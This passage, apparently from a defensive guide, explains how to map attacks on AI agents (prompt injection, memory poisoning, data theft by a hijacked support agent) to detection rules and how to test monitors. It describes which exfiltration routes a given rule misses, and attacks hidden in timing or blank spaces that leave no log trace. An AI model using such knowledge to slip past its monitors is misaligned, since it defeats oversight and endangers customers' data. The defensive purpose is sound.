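Implementation coverage differs from recall because it gives every implementation equal weight, even though attackers use some more often than others. With coverage of 2/8, recall could be close to 90% if nine in ten attackers used the two observable implementations, but it would be zero if attackers knew the rules and chose from the other six. The calculator also works from the text of the rules, so a good score doesn't prove that the necessary logs are arriving.

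The calculator's published mappings are for Windows records, so it can't score rules for agents, but a defender can apply the idea by hand. To leak another customer's invoice to an attacker, the invented support agent could email the file or run a script that uploads it to a website. A rule that searches the mail server's log could detect the email but not the upload. The company would have a working rule for invoice theft that covers only one of these two implementations.

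### What technique percentages are good for

Security teams can use technique labels to find rules on the same subject, even when vendors write them in different query languages. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules four public collections contain for each technique, so a team that has none for a technique can see where to look for one to adapt.

Technique labels can also help organise more concrete work. *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, includes searches that an organisation should be able to run, such as finding a given internet address across all its network traffic. A team can test these searches directly.

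Coverage percentages are also quick and cheap to produce. *Stop measuring ATT&CK coverage* describes an open-source tool that assesses a company's Microsoft security products in about ten minutes for about 15 cents. A small team could not test every technique that quickly.

The chart is probably most useful for finding techniques that have no rules. Help Net Security reports that, in a trial of the Equinox service, a review found that a customer could increase its coverage from 59 of 222 techniques (27%) to 136 (61%) without more alerts. These are the vendor's figures for one customer, and the increase is in labelled techniques, not in attacks caught. But the review gave the customer a list of rules to consider.

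A technique without any rules deserves attention because it may go undetected, but the team should also check for a rule under another label, as the nslookup example shows. For a technique with a rule, the team should find out which implementations the rule can observe and whether it works.

### More specific labels in ATT&CK

According to Virkud and colleagues, MITRE's detection advice was too vague for nine of the 53 techniques that had no commercial rule. Version 18 of ATT&CK replaced such general advice with detection strategies made up of specific analytics. Each analytic describes an observable behaviour and has its own identifier.

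*From text to telemetry* illustrates the change with attackers who move between Windows machines through shared folders. The old advice might have been to watch for unauthorised accounts or programs accessing those folders. Version 18 has analytics for particular behaviours, such as creating a service on another machine. Defenders can also now distinguish encoded PowerShell commands from ones that download code, where they previously had one broad technique.

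The new identifiers let a rule's author state more exactly what the rule is meant to detect. They do not show that the rule works or is hard to evade. A team can still mark a whole technique as covered after implementing only one of its analytics.

According to Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, the current version of ATT&CK, 20.0, has 479 sub-techniques (specific variants of techniques) and a new entry for AI prompt injection. The company in the support-agent example could mark that entry as covered after writing one rule that searches incoming tickets for suspicious wording. That rule would miss the same instructions if they reached the agent through a web page, a screenshot or its own memory.

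## Mapping attack classes to detection rules and finding the gaps

A coverage map is a table with one row for each attack class. It records which log would show the attack, which rules search that log, and whether those rules have worked in a test. A defender builds one in six steps:

1. Choose a list of attacks.
2. Remove only the rows that cannot apply, and write down why.
3. Split each remaining class into implementations.
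4. Name the log and the field that would show each implementation.
5. Attach the rules that search that field.
6. Record whether each rule has raised an alert in a test.

The list comes before the rules because a team that starts with its existing rules will tend to list only the attacks they address.

### Choosing the list of attacks

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is detailed and growing quickly. MITRE counted 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, from September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the November release. Adam Lin, who maintains a set of detection rules for agents, has since counted 113. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

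OWASP, a community organisation known for its lists of common software risks, published a much shorter list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present its ten categories and match most to a known incident. For example, they place EchoLeak, in which hidden text made an AI assistant leak data, under "agent goal hijack". Some categories need no attacker, such as "rogue agents", which includes agents that conceal their actions or pursue goals of their own.

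Uber's security team wrote a third list for its own agents. Li and colleagues combined public frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's work, with published incidents and Uber's telemetry. The list contains 17 techniques under five tactics.

| Catalogue | Rows | What one row describes | Row for an injected support ticket | Share of the list that one such rule "covers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for agents | 10 | A broad kind of risk | Agent goal hijack | 10% |
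| Uber's list | 17 | One way of attacking an agent that uses MCP | Indirect prompt injection | 6% |
| ATLAS, by Lin's count | 113 | One way of attacking an AI system, including its training data and model files | LLM prompt injection | 0.9% |

The last column uses the usual method, which counts a row as covered if at least one rule is labelled with it. The same rule adds 11 times as much to the coverage percentage for OWASP's list as for ATLAS. Broad categories also overlap. Stealing another customer's invoice involves a hijacked goal, a misused email tool and abused access rights, so one rule with three labels could cover 30% of OWASP's list.

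Counting tactics instead of techniques has a similar effect. Expel (2026), a security monitoring company, advertises coverage of 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics, or 81%. Thirteen rules, one for each tactic, could in principle produce that figure while addressing only 13 of the 84 techniques in the November 2025 release (15%).

Li and colleagues used Uber's list of 17 attack techniques to compare eight earlier benchmarks for agent security. Each covered between three and six of the techniques (18–35%). Benchmarks with more tasks did not always cover more techniques. AgentSafetyBench has 2,000 tasks but covers four techniques, while AgentHarm covers six with 110 tasks. A detector could therefore earn a perfect score on a well-known benchmark without being tested on most of the techniques on Uber's list. Uber's own benchmark covers all 17, but Li and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the list,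 and another team's list would give different results.

Uber's list has an omission too, since none of its 17 rows is named memory poisoning, although "semantic data poisoning" and "long-term goal hijacking" come close. OWASP has a category for it, and ATLAS has a sub-technique. A company whose agent keeps memory between sessions could overlook the attack if it consulted only Uber's list.

A team that has labelled its rules with ATT&CK techniques can't simply convert those labels to ATLAS. Rahi and colleagues found that ATLAS publishes cross-references for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques in their healthcare study. They used their own judgement to match the rest at the level of tactics.

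Most companies would probably do best with their own list, about as detailed as Uber's, with an ATLAS identifier on each row where one exists. The identifiers let other teams check what a row means. Next to every coverage percentage, the company should publish the list and the version of any catalogue it draws on. A company that maps detection rules to all 84 techniques in the November 2025 release has 100% coverage of that release but 74% of Lin's 113, assuming that MITRE has withdrawn none of the 84.

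### A longer list for multi-agent systems

Companies whose agents work together may need rows that these lists lack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 main threats to such systems in nine categories and scores 16 security frameworks against them. A language model generated about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of multi-agent software, and an expert in agentic systems reviewed them.

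OWASP's work on agents ranked first with 65.3%. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led for the phases in which a company develops and operates its agents. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

OWASP's 65.3% is probably its share of the maximum score, not the share of threats it covers. The study uses a three-point scale that appears to run from 1 to 3, so 65.3% would correspond to an average of 1.96 (0.653 × 3), just under the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum to expect. On such a scale, a framework with the lowest possible score on every threat would still receive 33%. If the scale were adjusted to run from 0% to 100%, an average of 1.96 would become 48%. This reading would also explain how OWASP could have the highest score when the study finds that no framework reached majority coverage of any category.

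The 16 frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, the possibility that an agent acts differently when it repeats a task, with an average of 1.23. Data leakage was next lowest at 1.34 and is a more practical concern for a company whose agents handle invoices.

These scores measure whether a framework's guidance addresses a threat, not whether a team can detect it, since most such frameworks contain no detection rules. Many of the 193 entries also describe design weaknesses. In one, an approval screen shows a person the words "Schedule follow-up emails" but hides five tool calls, including a query that reads 50,000 customer records, and no log search would fix this. The list is more useful for finding threats a team may have forgotten than as a denominator for detection coverage, particularly because a language model generated the candidates and the first review relied on one expert.

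### Removing rows that cannot apply

Every catalogue contains attacks that cannot affect a given company. ATLAS has an entry called "AI agent clickbait", which lures agents that operate a web browser. The invented support agent works through tools and scripts and has no browser, so the company can remove that row. It should record the reason, the date and the change that would require restoring the row, which in this case is giving the agent a browser.

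The coverage matrix must keep rows for techniques that monitoring cannot detect. ARMO, a security vendor, lists several kinds of ATLAS technique that runtime monitoring tools cannot see: attacks during training, supply-chain compromises while software is being built, and model theft. It assigns others, such as service accounts with too many privileges, to tools that check configuration. ARMO recommends naming these techniques in the coverage report instead of padding the matrix to make it look complete.

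It can be hard to tell whether an attack class doesn't apply to a company or the company just can't detect it. For example, a company that rents its model has no training data for an attacker to poison, but its provider does, and a poisoned model could still harm the company's customers. Data poisoning should therefore stay on the company's list, with a note that detection depends on the provider.

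Wrongly removing a row raises the percentage, and nobody will notice unless the company keeps the list of removals. A reviewer should read that list before the percentage.

### Splitting a class into implementations

The next step is to break each class into the behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. Catalogues help only partly, because they divide attacks for other purposes. ATLAS, for example, splits prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. *SoK* (2026), which breaks prompt injection into its components, treats these as differences in delivery channel and leaves them out of its scheme.

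Monitoring teams can sensibly start with the channel, because it determines which log contains the text. Instructions in a ticket body, an attached document, a screenshot and a web page may leave four different records. Within any channel, an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways, so no team can list every phrasing as a separate implementation. A team can instead treat each channel as one implementation and measure how well a text-matching rule detects rephrased requests by testing it on many samples.

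The split needs some thought, as the theft of an invoice shows. The agent can upload the file with a script or email it, and email covers two cases. The attacker can ask the agent to send the invoice to an address other than the ticket sender's, or can open the ticket from the address that is to receive the invoice, so that the agent simply replies to the sender.

| Implementation | Log | Fields a rule needs |
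|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a third address | Mail log, with the ticket number attached | Recipient; address of the customer on the ticket |
| The agent replies to the attacker's own ticket | Document store or gateway log | Owner of the document; customer on the ticket |
| A script uploads the file | Operating-system and network logs | File opened; destination |

Naming the field as well as the log prevents a common error. The company may keep a complete mail log but have no field that shows which customer a message concerned. A chart that listed only log sources would make the rule look ready to write, and an analyst would discover the missing field only when trying to write it.

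### Attaching a rule

A Sigma rule for the first of these implementations could look like this. The rule and the deployment are both invented, and the field names would depend on the company's software.

```yaml
title: Support agent emails someone other than the customer
status: experimental
logsource:
  product: support_agent
  service: mail
detection:
  sent:
    action: send_email
  to_customer:
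    recipient|fieldref: ticket_customer_email
  condition: sent and not to_customer
falsepositives:
  - Customer asks for a copy to go to an accountant
level: high
tags:
  - owasp.asi01
```

The "logsource" part specifies which records the search system reads. The "detection" part defines two conditions, that the agent sent an email and that the recipient's address equals the address on the ticket. The rule raises an alert when the first is true and the second is not. The tag at the end, which is the only part a coverage chart would use, is the label for "agent goal hijack" in OWASP's list.

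The rule would also catch the delayed version of the theft, because that email also goes to someone other than the customer. It misses the other two implementations, because in one the attacker opened the ticket and so is the customer, and in the other a script uploads the invoice without sending an email. The rule could also fail if the harness stopped filling in the customer's address, depending on how the search system treats an empty field.

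A rule that compared the invoice's owner with the customer on the ticket would detect both email implementations if the agent fetched the invoice through a logged tool.

### Open rule sets for agents

Defenders can adopt existing rules as well as write their own. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) describes an open project of the same name (ATR), which had more than 400 rules by June 2026. Each rule specifies a pattern, the field to search for it, and test cases the rule must pass. Microsoft and Cisco have added ATR rules to their security tools.

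The project reports that its rules address all ten OWASP categories and 78 of the 85 techniques (92%) in SAFE-MCP, a list of attacks on systems that use MCP. Lin, who maintains the project, reported that its rules covered 100 of 113 ATLAS techniques (88%) when it had 344 rules.

But an earlier version of the project's website already listed ATR as covering all ten OWASP categories when it had only 100 rules, and the SAFE-MCP figure was also 78 of 85. Adding more than 300 rules changed neither number, though it may have made detection much better within each category.

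The project also publishes its recall on several collections of hostile prompts, and the results range from nearly perfect to zero:

| Test collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| Real-world jailbreaks from garak, NVIDIA's testing tool for language models | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| All of garak's attack families | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench and PromptInject | 0.0% |

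Some of the low scores are less serious than they look. AdvBench, for example, consists of harmful requests to a chatbot, which a rule set for attacks on agents has little reason to flag. The zero on PromptInject is more serious because its prompts try to override an application's instructions, as an attacker's ticket would. According to Lin, every rule in these tests had passed its own test cases, so passing those cases does not show how a rule performs on text its author did not foresee.

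The scores are low because ATR's rules match patterns in text, so they detect attacks with a recognisable structure but miss those that express the same intent in other words. The project acknowledges this gap and advises users to combine the rules with sandboxes, human review of high-risk actions and a separate service that handles credentials.

ATR's Python engine, pyATR, has further limits. According to its documentation, it cannot detect sequences or analyse several turns together, and it has no language model to judge unclear cases. Its operators can compare a field with a fixed pattern or number but not with another field, so a user could not directly express the rule that compares an email's recipient with the customer on the ticket.

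Other open collections have similar designs. In *I mapped all 84 MITRE ATLAS techniques to AI agent detection rules*, AKAVLABS claims complete coverage of the November 2025 catalogue but gives no test results. The post also labels prompt injection AML.T0054, whereas *SoK* lists that identifier as jailbreaking and prompt injection as AML.T0051. The same developers' software package, *atlas-detect*, has 97 rules for 97 techniques, so detecting each technique depends on one text pattern. The developers plan to cover OWASP's agent list and use language models to detect techniques that evade the patterns (Akav Labs).

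A smaller set from InnerWarden has 71 rules in nine categories. Its rules can search user input, the arguments of a tool call and the tool's response, separately or all at once. If a script edited the support agent's memory file, the edit itself might not appear in any of these.

These collections are worth trying as a low-effort first pass over incoming text. Lin reports a false-positive rate of 0.20% on harmless agent skills. That would be low enough for many companies if it held for their own traffic, but skills and customer tickets are quite different kinds of text. Companies will also still need rules specific to their business, because an outside author cannot know, for example, which customer owns an invoice.

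### Recording the test status

A rule's test status should include the date, the implementation tested and the system that ran the rule. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) shows why the system should be recorded. Maiorano's program uses templates to convert each successful simulated attack into a starter Sigma rule, so the same attack always produces the same rule. Each rule links back to the simulation it came from.

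All 17 simulated attacks on a language model application produced a rule, and all 17 rules converted correctly into the query languages of two log-search products, so a coverage chart would show 100%. Maiorano then ran the rules on 50 AdvBench prompts that had not been used to write the templates. The first version of the rules, which matched only keywords, flagged none. An improved version flagged 30 when it ran inside the program that generated the rules, but only 15 when it ran in a real log-search system. Maiorano attributes the difference to a compatibility layer between the two.

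AdvBench does not contain attacks on agents, so the 30% recall doesn't estimate recall on injected tickets. The loss of half the detections between one system and another is more widely relevant, because it means a team should test a rule in the system that will run it, even if the rule has worked elsewhere.

The live rules also flagged 7.7% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the hypothetical support agent's 10,000 monthly sessions would produce about 770 false alarms. Maiorano describes the rules as starting points for an analyst and does not claim they are ready for production.

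### Five percentages from one map

Suppose the support company's finished map lists 12 attack classes with 30 known implementations. The four checks in the table are whether the class has a labelled rule, whether the company collects the log that the rule needs, whether the rule has fired in a test, and whether its false alarms are tolerable. A class can pass a check only if it has passed the ones before it.

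| Attack class (invented) | Checks passed | Implementations detected | First gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of another customer's documents | All four | 1 of 3 | None for the class as a whole |
| Theft of passwords and keys | All four | 2 of 3 | None for the class as a whole |
| Malicious code in scripts | All four | 2 of 3 | None for the class as a whole |
| Altered or imitation tools | All four | 1 of 2 | None for the class as a whole |
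| Injected instructions | Rule, log, test | 2 of 4 | Noisy rule |
| Searching for valuable documents | Rule, log, test | 1 of 2 | Noisy rule |
| Deletion of files | Rule, log | 0 of 2 | Untested rule |
| Phishing emails to customers | Rule, log | 0 of 2 | Untested rule |
| Memory poisoning | Rule | 0 of 3 | Missing log |
| Spread to the billing agent | Rule | 0 of 2 | Missing log |
| Exhausting the agent's budget | None | 0 of 2 | Missing rule |
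| Testing injected text outside the company | None | 0 of 2 | No trace |

The company could truthfully report any of five figures from this map, and each answers a different question.

| Figure | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10 of 12 classes | For how many classes has someone written a rule? |
| 67% | 8 of 12 classes | For how many does that rule have the records it needs? |
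| 50% | 6 of 12 classes | For how many has a rule caught at least one implementation in a test? |
| 33% | 4 of 12 classes | For how many can analysts also cope with the false alarms? |
| 30% | 9 of 30 implementations | How many of the known ways of attacking raised an alert in a test? |

An engineer planning next month's work might want the 83%, because it reflects the two classes without a rule. The person responsible for logging can use the drop from 83% to 67% to see how many rules lack the records they need. A manager who wants to know how often monitoring would help in practice needs the last two figures.

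The 33% and the 30% are close only by coincidence. The 33% includes document theft, even though the rules miss two of its three implementations. Across the four classes that pass every check, the rules detect six of 11 implementations. The 30% does not account for false alarms. Three of the nine detected implementations belong to classes with noisy rules, and excluding them lowers the figure to 20% (6/30).

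None of the five is recall, which also depends on how often attackers use each implementation.

The example also shows that measured coverage depends heavily on which attack classes are listed. If the company removed the two classes for which it has no rule, the first figure would rise from 83% to 100%. Classes like the attacker's private testing should stay on the list, even though the company might argue for removing them because nobody could detect them.

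### Sorting gaps by remedy

The gaps in the example need five different kinds of work, often by different people, so marking a gap only as "not covered" leaves the next step unclear.

| Gap | What to do | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Write the blind spot down, and prevent or detect a later step | Whoever controls the agent's permissions |
| Missing log | Record the event, or add the missing field | The harness or platform team |
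| Missing rule | Write or adopt one | Detection engineers |
| Untested rule | Carry out the attack in a safe environment | Testers |
| Noisy rule | Add context that separates attacks from ordinary work | Detection engineers and analysts |

A team should fix the earliest gap in each row first. The company's rule for memory poisoning searches for suspicious retrievals, but the agent framework inserts memories into the prompt without logging the retrievals. Refining the rule would not help until the framework logs them.

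Once the missing log exists, the attack class still has a gap because its detection rule is untested. The rule has never run on real records and may be noisy, so a plan to close a logging gap should include time for testing. If the rule fails its test, the team has to return to an earlier step, because the cause could be a missing field as easily as a fault in the rule.

Deleting a noisy rule is seldom the best way to reduce false alerts. For example, the rule for injected instructions flags legitimate tickets that ask the agent to email a document. The company could stop sending those alerts to analysts and use them only to raise the priority of another alert, such as one for an email to a stranger. It would then lose early warning of attacks that trigger only the first rule, and it should record that loss in the map.

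When an attack class passes all four checks, each implementation of it still needs to be sorted in the same way. The uploaded invoice may lack a log, while the invoice sent to the attacker's own ticket address may lack only a rule. Marking the whole class as "covered" would hide both gaps.

### Ranking the gaps

No team can fix every gap at once, so teams usually prioritize them by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by the harm it would do. Both are uncertain, and likelihood is usually harder to estimate.

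Rahi and colleagues use a simple rule to rank conventional attack techniques against healthcare in tiers. The top tier includes any technique used by at least ten of the entities in their data, and any technique linked to software flaws that ransomware attackers are known to exploit. The threshold drops to six entities if ATT&CK lists two or fewer data sources for detecting the technique, so a moderately common technique can reach the top tier when evidence for detecting it is scarce.

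That makes sense for ranking danger, but it may not produce the best order of work. A technique with no data source could rank very high even though a detection engineer can do nothing about it. The remedy then is to limit what the agent can do. The thresholds also count how many entities use a technique but don't measure how much harm each use causes.

For attacks on AI, ATLAS offers a rougher guide to likelihood. MITRE rates the maturity of each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter the catalogue by these levels, as Cunningham and Dotter note. A realized technique should generally rank above a feasible one that would do similar harm, but the level only describes the existing evidence and does not measure how often the technique is used.

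A company's own incidents are better evidence. At Uber, leaks of credentials and other data were relatively common, while the other kinds of attack on the team's list were extremely rare. That is a good reason for a similar company to fix gaps in credential monitoring first. But Uber could count only the incidents it detected, so some categories may look rare partly because its detector is worse at finding them.

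When the evidence is this thin, ranges reflect the uncertainty better than single numbers. Suppose the support company estimates that memory poisoning would succeed once every two to 20 years and cost $100,000 each time. The expected loss is $5,000 to $50,000 a year. The company also expects attackers to exhaust the agent's budget two to four times a year, which would cost $1,000 each time, or $2,000 to $4,000 a year. Memory poisoning ranks higher even at the bottom of its range, so the company doesn't need a better estimate to choose between them.

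Suppose the range for file deletion is $2,000 to $20,000. It overlaps with both of the other ranges, so harm and likelihood don't settle where file deletion ranks, but the time each remedy takes can. The company already has a rule and a log for file deletion, and a test might take an afternoon, whereas logging every memory retrieval could take weeks. It would be reasonable to run the test first.

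Some fixes close several gaps at once. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without constant supervision. It mapped attack patterns to ATLAS and diagrammed how the steps connect, in order to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the support deployment, outgoing connections are a chokepoint because invoice theft, key theft and malware downloads can all depend on them. Logging the destinations that scripts contact, with a rule for unfamiliar ones, could therefore be more useful than three separate rules, even if it is not the top priority for any single class on the map.

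## Testing detection for each attack class

Two rows in the support company's invented coverage map, file deletion and phishing emails, have a rule and the log it needs but no test. To fill that gap, the company has to attack a copy of its own agent and check what its monitoring reports. A test of one implementation has five steps:

1. Write down which rule should fire and what would prove that the attack worked.
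2. Run the attack in an isolated copy of the system that holds only fake data.
3. Confirm that the attack had its intended effect.
4. Check whether the intended rule fired, and how long it took.
5. Run harmless tasks that resemble the attack, and count the alerts they cause.

Testers have to write the plan before they run the attack. Otherwise, a tester who sees an unrelated alert may decide afterwards that it was the right one.

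### Running the attack safely

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, describe a safe test set-up in detail. They recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent, 2,822 of which contained an attack. Each session ran in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The credentials were fake, the attacker's addresses came from ranges that internet standards set aside for testing, and a lab server intercepted all outgoing traffic. A program rejected any attack that named a real credential file or a real outside address.

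The fake data matter more than the container. King and colleagues warn that a capable agent might escape from a container, but it would still hold only fake credentials. The support company could likewise use invented customers and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. The copy should send its logs to the search system the company uses in production, because Maiorano's rules lost half their detections when moved from one system to another.

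Safety measures can also change the evidence a test produces. In King and colleagues' lab, connections to the attacker's address always succeeded because the lab's own server answered them. Real attack traffic would look different, so a rule that depends on connection details could pass the test and fail in production.

Testers who run several attacks at once need to know which events belong to which attack. King and colleagues tested whether events from simultaneous sessions were logged separately by running 30 tagged sessions, three at a time. None of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong session's log.

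### Confirming that the attack worked

An attack can fail because the agent refuses the malicious instruction or never reads it. King and colleagues therefore wrote a success condition for nearly every attack, such as a process opening a credential file and then sending data to the attacker's address. Fewer than half of the sessions with an attack met its success condition.

| What happened | Sessions | Share |
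|---|---|---|
| The attack had its intended effect | 1,358 | 48% |
| The agent never used the tampered tool or text | 1,002 | 36% |
| The agent used it, but the effect did not appear | 396 | 14% |
| The attack leaves no trace in the logs, so they could not confirm it | 66 | 2% |

If a detector flagged every successful attack and nothing else, a team that counted all 2,822 sessions as attacks would measure its recall as 48%. Counting failed attempts as attacks can also make a detector look better than it is. A rule that matches suspicious phrases may fire on the text of a ticket that the agent ignores, which would show the team that the rule recognises attempts but not whether it would detect a theft.

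Three of the 17 kinds of attack never succeeded because the agent refused. A refused attack doesn't test whether monitoring would detect a successful one, and the company may later switch to a model that complies. Testers can instead run a script that makes the tool calls a hijacked agent would make. The script can test rules that search tool calls and system events, but not rules that search the agent's reasoning.

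King and colleagues judge whether an attack succeeded using the same logs as the detectors. An attack that appears in neither the trajectory nor the system record therefore can't count as successful, and the 66 untraceable sessions count as non-attacks. Those sessions used methods such as false content in a tool's response, signals in the timing of calls, and messages hidden in blank spaces. Recall measured this way covers only observable attacks, so it may overstate recall for all successful attacks. A company can avoid this problem by confirming success from outside its monitoring. For the stolen invoice, a tester would check whether the file arrived in the attacker's test mailbox.

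### Recording which rule fired, and when

The result of each test depends on both the attack and the alert, as the invoice theft shows.

| Did the invoice arrive? | Alert | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | From the intended rule | A detection |
| Yes | Only from another rule | A detection, but a failure of the intended rule |
| Yes | None | A miss |
| No | From any rule | A detected attempt, in a separate count |
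| No | None | No result for rules that look for the theft |

An alert from another rule is useful, but the company shouldn't rely on that rule until someone understands why it fired. It may have matched an incidental detail of the test, such as an unusual filename.

The tester should also record when the attack began, when the harm occurred and when the alert reached an analyst. Uber's detector took an average of 18.5 seconds per task on its benchmark and finished 95% of tasks within 38 seconds. Those times exclude the wait for Uber's hourly data collection, which only a test of the whole system would measure. King and colleagues mention a benchmark called StepShield that scores monitors on both whether and when they detect harm.

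### Choosing difficult harmless tasks

Harmless tasks should use the same tools as the attack and produce similar records. For invoice theft, one such task is a ticket from an honest customer who wants a copy of an invoice sent to an accountant.

Testing a detector against easy harmless tasks would make it look more accurate than it is. In King and colleagues' 1,225 harmless sessions, agents started programs, opened files and contacted outside servers, as in the attacks. The median harmless session and the median successful attack both made seven requests to start a program. A rule that flagged sessions with more than 63 such requests would wrongly flag about 1% of the harmless sessions but catch fewer than 10% of the successful attacks, because 90% of those made 26 requests or fewer. If the harmless sessions had been short conversations that started no programs, the same count might have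 separated the two groups well.

Detectors that combined many measurements did better. King and colleagues also removed a whole family of attacks from the training data and tested on that family, a precaution needed for any detector trained on examples. A small language model that read only system events scored an average AUROC of 0.922 in these tests. The default rules of Falco, a well-known open-source monitor for Linux systems, scored 0.572, barely better than guessing. Falco's developers wrote those rules for ordinary servers, so good results there did not mean the rules would work well on agents.

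### Uber's detector and its benchmark

ADR, Uber's two-tier detector, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its fast first tier. This tier looks for warning signs such as injection phrases, credential requests, privilege changes and risky combinations of ordinary steps, and is meant to dismiss only clearly harmless sessions. The second tier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, investigates the remaining sessions and chooses which background sources to consult.

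The 302 tasks in Uber's benchmark use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls. Li and colleagues adapted some tasks from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4 write new harmless ones. The 42 attacks draw on published incidents and Uber's threat intelligence, and include breaches of company policy.

ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. GuardAgent, which checks an agent's behaviour against written policies, caught nine attacks and raised 30 false alarms. Meta's LlamaFirewall caught eight and raised 40. The comparison probably favours ADR, because the same team created both the detector and the benchmark.

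Li and colleagues also removed parts of ADR one at a time. Most of the counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Version of ADR | Attacks caught | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 of 42 | 66.7% | 0 |
| Without the first tier | 33 of 41 | 80.5% | 2 |
| Without source-code lookups | 24 of 42 | 57.1% | 5 |
| Without threat intelligence | 24 of 41 | 58.5% | 2 |
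| Without policy lookups | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 0 |

No whole number out of 42 gives 80.5%, but 33 out of 41 does, so some versions apparently ran on one or two fewer attacks. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The smaller denominator also accounts for the change from 66.7% to 67.5% with policy lookups, which may make the lookups look slightly harmful in the table. Publishing counts beside percentages would prevent this confusion.

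The first tier's effect is more serious. Without it, ADR caught about five more attacks, so GPT-4o had probably dismissed about a third of the 14 that the complete system missed. The second tier can't catch an attack it never receives, so a team should measure each tier's recall separately. The first tier does save time and money, since it settled 41% of the tasks in an average of 2.3 seconds, while tasks that went on to the second tier took about 30 seconds.

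### How much a small sample can show

A recall of 67% on 42 attacks is an estimate, and another 42 attacks of the same kinds would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval suits small samples. It includes every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂ in n tests:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

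The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and true rates. About 95% of observed rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate.

ADR caught all five attacks that bypass security controls, so p̂ = 1 and n = 5. Squaring both sides gives (1 − p)² ≤ 3.84 × p(1 − p)/5. Dividing by 1 − p leaves 1 − p ≤ 0.768p, so p must be at least 1/1.768, or 57%. A detector that misses 43% of such attacks could plausibly catch five out of five. The simpler textbook formula uses p̂ instead of p under the square root and would give 100% ± 0, which is too certain for a sample of five.

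For any result, with z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Applied to ADR's results by tactic, the formula gives wide ranges.

| Tactic | Techniques | Attacks caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 6 | 13 of 19 | 68% | 46–85% |
| Permission abuse | 2 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4–62% |
| Security control bypass | 3 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
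| Reasoning and data manipulation | 4 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 27–81% |
| Operational impact | 2 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 51–100% |
| **All** | **17** | **28 of 42** | **67%** | **52–79%** |

The intervals for all five tactics include 60%, so the table doesn't support a firm ranking. The contrast between one in five and five in five is still suggestive, because a split that uneven would occur only about 5% of the time if ADR were equally good at both tactics. But five tactics allow ten such comparisons, and one of them could easily look striking by chance. Uber has good reason to investigate permission abuse, but the 20% figure is too uncertain to quote as ADR's recall for that tactic.

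When a detector catches every attack in a test, the lower end of the interval is n/(n + 3.84), where n is the number of attacks. The lower end first exceeds 90% at 35 attacks and 95% at 73. The support company would need 420 tests to get the lower end above 90% in all 12 classes on its map, so it should probably reserve large samples for the most harmful classes.

These intervals account only for chance. They assume the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the company will face. Running one scripted attack 35 times would not give 35 independent tests, so Leong counted distinct configurations instead of runs.

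The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 260 tasks is (1 − f)²⁶⁰. It falls to 5% when f is about 1.2%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with seeing none. The rule of three approximates this one-sided limit as 3/n, where n is the number of tasks. The two-sided Wilson interval extends slightly higher, to 1.5%. At Uber's 10,000 sessions a day, a rate near 1.2% would mean about 115 false alarms daily. The true rate could also be far lower. To show that it is below 0.1%, Uber would need about 3,000 harmless tasks without an alert, and even that rate would allow up to ten false alarms a day.

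### How an average can hide an undetected class

Overall recall is the average of the recall for each class, weighted by that class's share of the attacks in the test. Initial access and execution makes up 45% of the attacks in Uber's test, and permission abuse only 12%. If half of all attacks were permission abuse and nothing else changed, ADR's measured rates would give an overall recall of 46% instead of 67%.

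An average can hide an attack class with no detections, as AgentSpy's 78% did with the Git backdoor. Suppose the support company tests 90 injected tickets and ten cases of memory poisoning. Its rules catch 88 of the tickets and none of the poisoning, so overall recall is 88%. If the company adds another 100 injected tickets and catches 98, recall rises to 93%, although its monitoring has not improved and still misses every case of memory poisoning.

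Averages by tactic can have the same problem. Uber's 19 initial-access attacks cover six techniques, or about three attacks each. The six misses could be scattered among the techniques or could be all the attacks from two of them. A reader can't tell which, because the published results are broken down only by tactic.

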